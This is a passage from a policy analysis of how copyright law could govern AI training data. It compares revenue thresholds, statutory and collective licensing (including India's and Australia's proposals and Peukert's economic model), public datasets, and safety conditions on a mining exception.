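The consultation also asked whether the rules should take account of a developer's size. A country could let developers train without licences if their annual revenue was below $500 million, the threshold in New York's RAISE Act. Companies like MiniMax and Z.ai would have qualified in 2025, and data costs could well have mattered to companies of that size. But a laboratory that had raised $2 billion and not yet sold anything would qualify too. A limit on computing power would exclude that laboratory, though it would also prevent small companies from using the exemption to reach the frontier.

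A large company could get around either limit by paying a small one to train a model and then buying the result. To prevent this, the law would need something like the EU's test of decisive influence. Kneschke failed to prove such influence in the LAION case.

If a company that grows past the threshold suddenly needs licences for everything it has used, it may prefer to stay small or sell itself to a larger competitor. The exemption is also hard to justify to a photographer, who loses as much when a five-person company copies a picture as when Google does.

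### A statutory licence

A statutory licence lets anyone copy in return for a payment the law or an agency sets. Copyright owners can't refuse a competitor, and no one has to negotiate, so Ross Intelligence could have trained on Westlaw's headnotes if such a licence had covered them and Ross had lawful access to them.

How developers pay for data largely determines which of them can enter the field. The small developer from the earlier example has $50 million of costs besides data and expects $200 million of revenue. A large developer might have $3 billion of costs besides data and $5 billion of revenue. The table shows what each would have left under four ways of paying for data, using invented rates.

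| Payment for data | Small developer pays | Small developer has left | Large developer pays | Large developer has left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate licences costing $300 million | $300 million | –$150 million | $300 million | $1.7 billion |
| Flat fee of $100 million | $100 million | $50 million | $100 million | $1.9 billion |
| 5% of revenue | $10 million | $140 million | $250 million | $1.75 billion |
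| 5% of revenue above $500 million | Nothing | $150 million | $225 million | $1.775 billion |

A share of revenue is much easier on a small developer than a flat fee, and it is due only once the developer has revenue. The last version also gives small companies relief without a sudden jump in cost when they cross the threshold. A university that never sold its model would pay nothing under either of the last two versions, so the law wouldn't need to define a research organisation.

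**India's proposal**

India has gone furthest in working out such a system. In December 2025, a committee led by its Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a mandatory licence covering all lawfully accessed copyright works. Right holders could not opt out, and developers would pay royalties when they commercialised their systems. According to the UK government, a government agency would collect the money and pass it to collective management organisations, which license works and collect royalties for many right holders. Those organisations would pay their right holders.

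The proposal has stalled. A public consultation ended on 6 February 2026, and the committee had promised a second paper at about the same time. It hadn't prepared one by 4 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

Meanwhile, a court has weakened the case for making developers pay. Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that on 24 July 2026, Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court refused the Indian news agency ANI a temporary order against OpenAI over the use of ANI's articles in training. On a preliminary view of the facts, the judge found that the training fell within India's existing fair dealing exception. If that view survives a full trial, the proposed licence would charge developers for something they can already do for free, and they would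 have good reason to oppose it.

Part of the judge's reasoning favours the committee's plan. Bansal thought developing a language model would be "economically unviable" if it required licences from multiple sources. A single mandatory licence would remove that difficulty, leaving only the question of price.

**The European Parliament's model**

*The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), commissioned by the European Parliament, makes the most detailed economic argument for a statutory licence. It uses a mathematical model to compare how four rules would affect society as a whole, including creators, AI companies and AI users.

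The model distinguishes between existing works and new ones. An exception gives developers access to existing works but raises no money for new ones. An exception with an opt-out also raises no money, and developers lose access to works as people opt out, so it ranks last. A licensing market pays for new works, but negotiating is so expensive that developers license only some of the existing ones. A statutory licence gives developers access to all existing works and pays for new ones, and it ranks first under most of the assumptions Peukert tried.

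That ranking depends on creators producing more when they expect to earn more, AI continuing to need fresh human work to stay valuable, and administration being cheap. People who use AI pay most of the royalty through higher prices, so a fee that is too high hurts them, while one that is too low pays for too little new work. The best fee therefore varies with the circumstances, and in an online version of the model, anyone can change how much of the royalty is passed on to customers, the cost of administration and the value of fresh data, and see how the best fee and the ranking of the four rules change.

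The assumption about incentives is the most open to doubt. Peukert cites evidence that creators reduce their output after learning that AI companies train on their works, and that activity on the programming forum Stack Overflow fell markedly after ChatGPT appeared. But people answer questions on Stack Overflow for free. If they stopped because programmers now ask ChatGPT, a small royalty is unlikely to bring them back.

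The model may also overstate the drawbacks of opt-outs. Peukert lists a lack of funding for new works as one of them, yet a publisher that opts out can still sell a licence. This matters because the Lisbon Council's Meta-funded study favoured opt-outs. The two studies disagree mostly about what happens to works after their owners opt out, and neither resolves that question.

The benefits to society as a whole could be large even if one company trained every important model, which is why Peukert wants strong competition enforcement alongside the licence.

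**Evasion, and Australia's version**

A royalty on revenue could lead to disputes about what counts as revenue. Google could put a model into its search engine and earn the money from advertisements. Another company could give away its model's weights and sell the computing power to run them. Nicola Searle of Goldsmiths, University of London, told the British consultation that a levy could draw on advertising revenue, subscriptions or retail prices, which would catch more of this income but take more work to administer. A developer could train abroad, so a country would have to charge for sales in its own market wherever the training took place, an idea the UK government calls untested.

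Australia is considering payment schemes too. In October 2025 its Attorney-General's Department ruled out a text and data mining exception and said it would examine a paid collective licensing system. According to Hamilton Locke's *No free pass for AI*, by mid-2026 the government was choosing between statutory, collective and voluntary licensing, with draft legislation to follow.

One reported version would protect developers from copyright claims if they paid into a fund or signed a set number of deals with right holders. The News/Media Alliance (2026) and other groups objected in an October letter to the prime minister that this would in effect be a broad exception. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026) warned in November that creators would receive a tiny fraction of what their work is worth. Both represent people who sell licences, but they are right that creators can't refuse to license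 their work if the law sets the price.

A quota of deals would be particularly bad for newcomers. Meta already has more than enough contracts with publishers to meet a modest quota, while a start-up would have to hire lawyers to sign deals it might not need. A company could also meet the quota cheaply by signing with dozens of tiny websites. Opponents include right holders and a former head of Australia's competition regulator, who prefers negotiated licences or court intervention and has warned of a constitutional challenge, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026).

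### Collective licensing

Collective licensing offers some of the same convenience, but right holders choose whether to take part. They join an organisation that sells one licence covering all its members' works. British organisations of this kind represented more than 600,000 right holders in 2024–25 and paid them over £2.5 billion. The Copyright Licensing Agency and two of its member organisations are developing a licence for generative AI training.

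A published tariff would let a start-up budget for data before approaching investors, but it would cover only some of the data. Nobody collects royalties for people who write forum posts or recipe blogs, and the owners of the most valuable catalogues may stay out. The BPI, which represents British record companies, said that collective licences earn only a fraction of what direct deals do.

Britain also allows extended collective licensing, which lets an organisation license works by non-members who haven't opted out. The organisation must show that it is significantly representative of the right holders affected, and get a minister's approval. Such a licence could cover out-of-print books whose owners nobody can find. But no such scheme was operating in Britain in March 2026, and individual payments might be small. If an AI licence raised £100 million a year, shared equally among 600,000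 people, each would get about £167 a year.

Developers haven't shown much enthusiasm either. Meta told the UK government that pressure to license collectively would make Britain "highly unattractive" for AI developers. Developers can decline a voluntary licence, and many will as long as they can train in the United States and argue fair use.

### Public datasets

A government could also provide the data. In January 2026 Britain announced a pilot for the Creative Content Exchange, a marketplace for digitised cultural material involving 12 institutions, and aimed to have a working version by the summer. The government intends to test several ways of charging, so universities and start-ups might still have to pay for the material.

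A free public collection would admit more developers, since it could save each newcomer from scanning and cleaning the same books. The simplest works to start with are those whose copyright has expired, which a library can scan and publish without permission. For works still under copyright, the government would have to buy the rights or change the law, because none of the British or European mining exceptions allows a library to hand out copies. The HPLT project ran into this problem with its web text.

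Google could also use a public collection, but it has its own scans and would gain much less than a newcomer. If the collection were free only for research, a company could evade the restriction by asking a university to download it. Making it free for everyone would avoid that and cost taxpayers no more once the scanning is done.

### Safety conditions on an exception

A legislature could let developers copy works for free only if they meet safety conditions, such as disclosing their training data or filtering out dangerous material. This is appealing because the exception is valuable, so the state can ask for something in return.

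Disclosure rules in the EU and California apply regardless of where a developer made its copies. The EU's AI Act requires a training data summary whether a company licensed the data or relied on an exception. The official template covers the main public datasets, the crawlers the company used, whether it trained on AI-generated data, and what it did to remove illegal content. California has required a high-level summary of training data from generative AI developers since January 2026.

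A condition on an exception would apply only to developers that need the exception. A company could avoid the condition by licensing its data or training in Virginia, and the largest developers can do either most easily. The condition would therefore apply mainly to universities and small firms, and would miss the models most likely to be dangerous.

Copyright is also an awkward way to enforce safety. The person entitled to sue is a right holder, who may have no interest in preventing biological weapons. If a developer lost the exception because its filter missed some dangerous virology papers, every photographer whose pictures it had copied could claim damages, although the papers had nothing to do with the photographers and the money would make nobody safer. A judge would have to decide whether the filter was good enough, which even specialists find difficult. A strict filtering condition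 could also block useful research. "Deep Ignorance" needed an unfiltered model to compare with its filtered ones.

Disclosure fits copyright better, because right holders and safety researchers both want to know what a developer copied. More than 90% of respondents to the British consultation's question on disclosure wanted developers to reveal their sources. Some proposed a public list of datasets, with details of individual works available on request. A similar right could help a researcher who suspects that a model learned a dangerous behavior from one website. The Startup Coalition warned that listing every work accurately would require manual checking that start-ups can't afford, so a list of datasets is probably the most a small firm could manage.

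A condition on the exception makes more sense for universities, whose research models might be exempt from the AI Act's safety duties. Besides secure storage of copies, the EU could require universities to keep records of their training data and show them to a safety regulator once a model passes a certain amount of computing. The regulator, not the right holders, would enforce the rule.

Even then, most safety terms would fit better in a grant of computing power. A university that wants to train a model that large will almost certainly need public chips or a company's help. A government that supplies the chips can write testing and security requirements into the contract, check that the university meets them during training, and stop the run if it doesn't.
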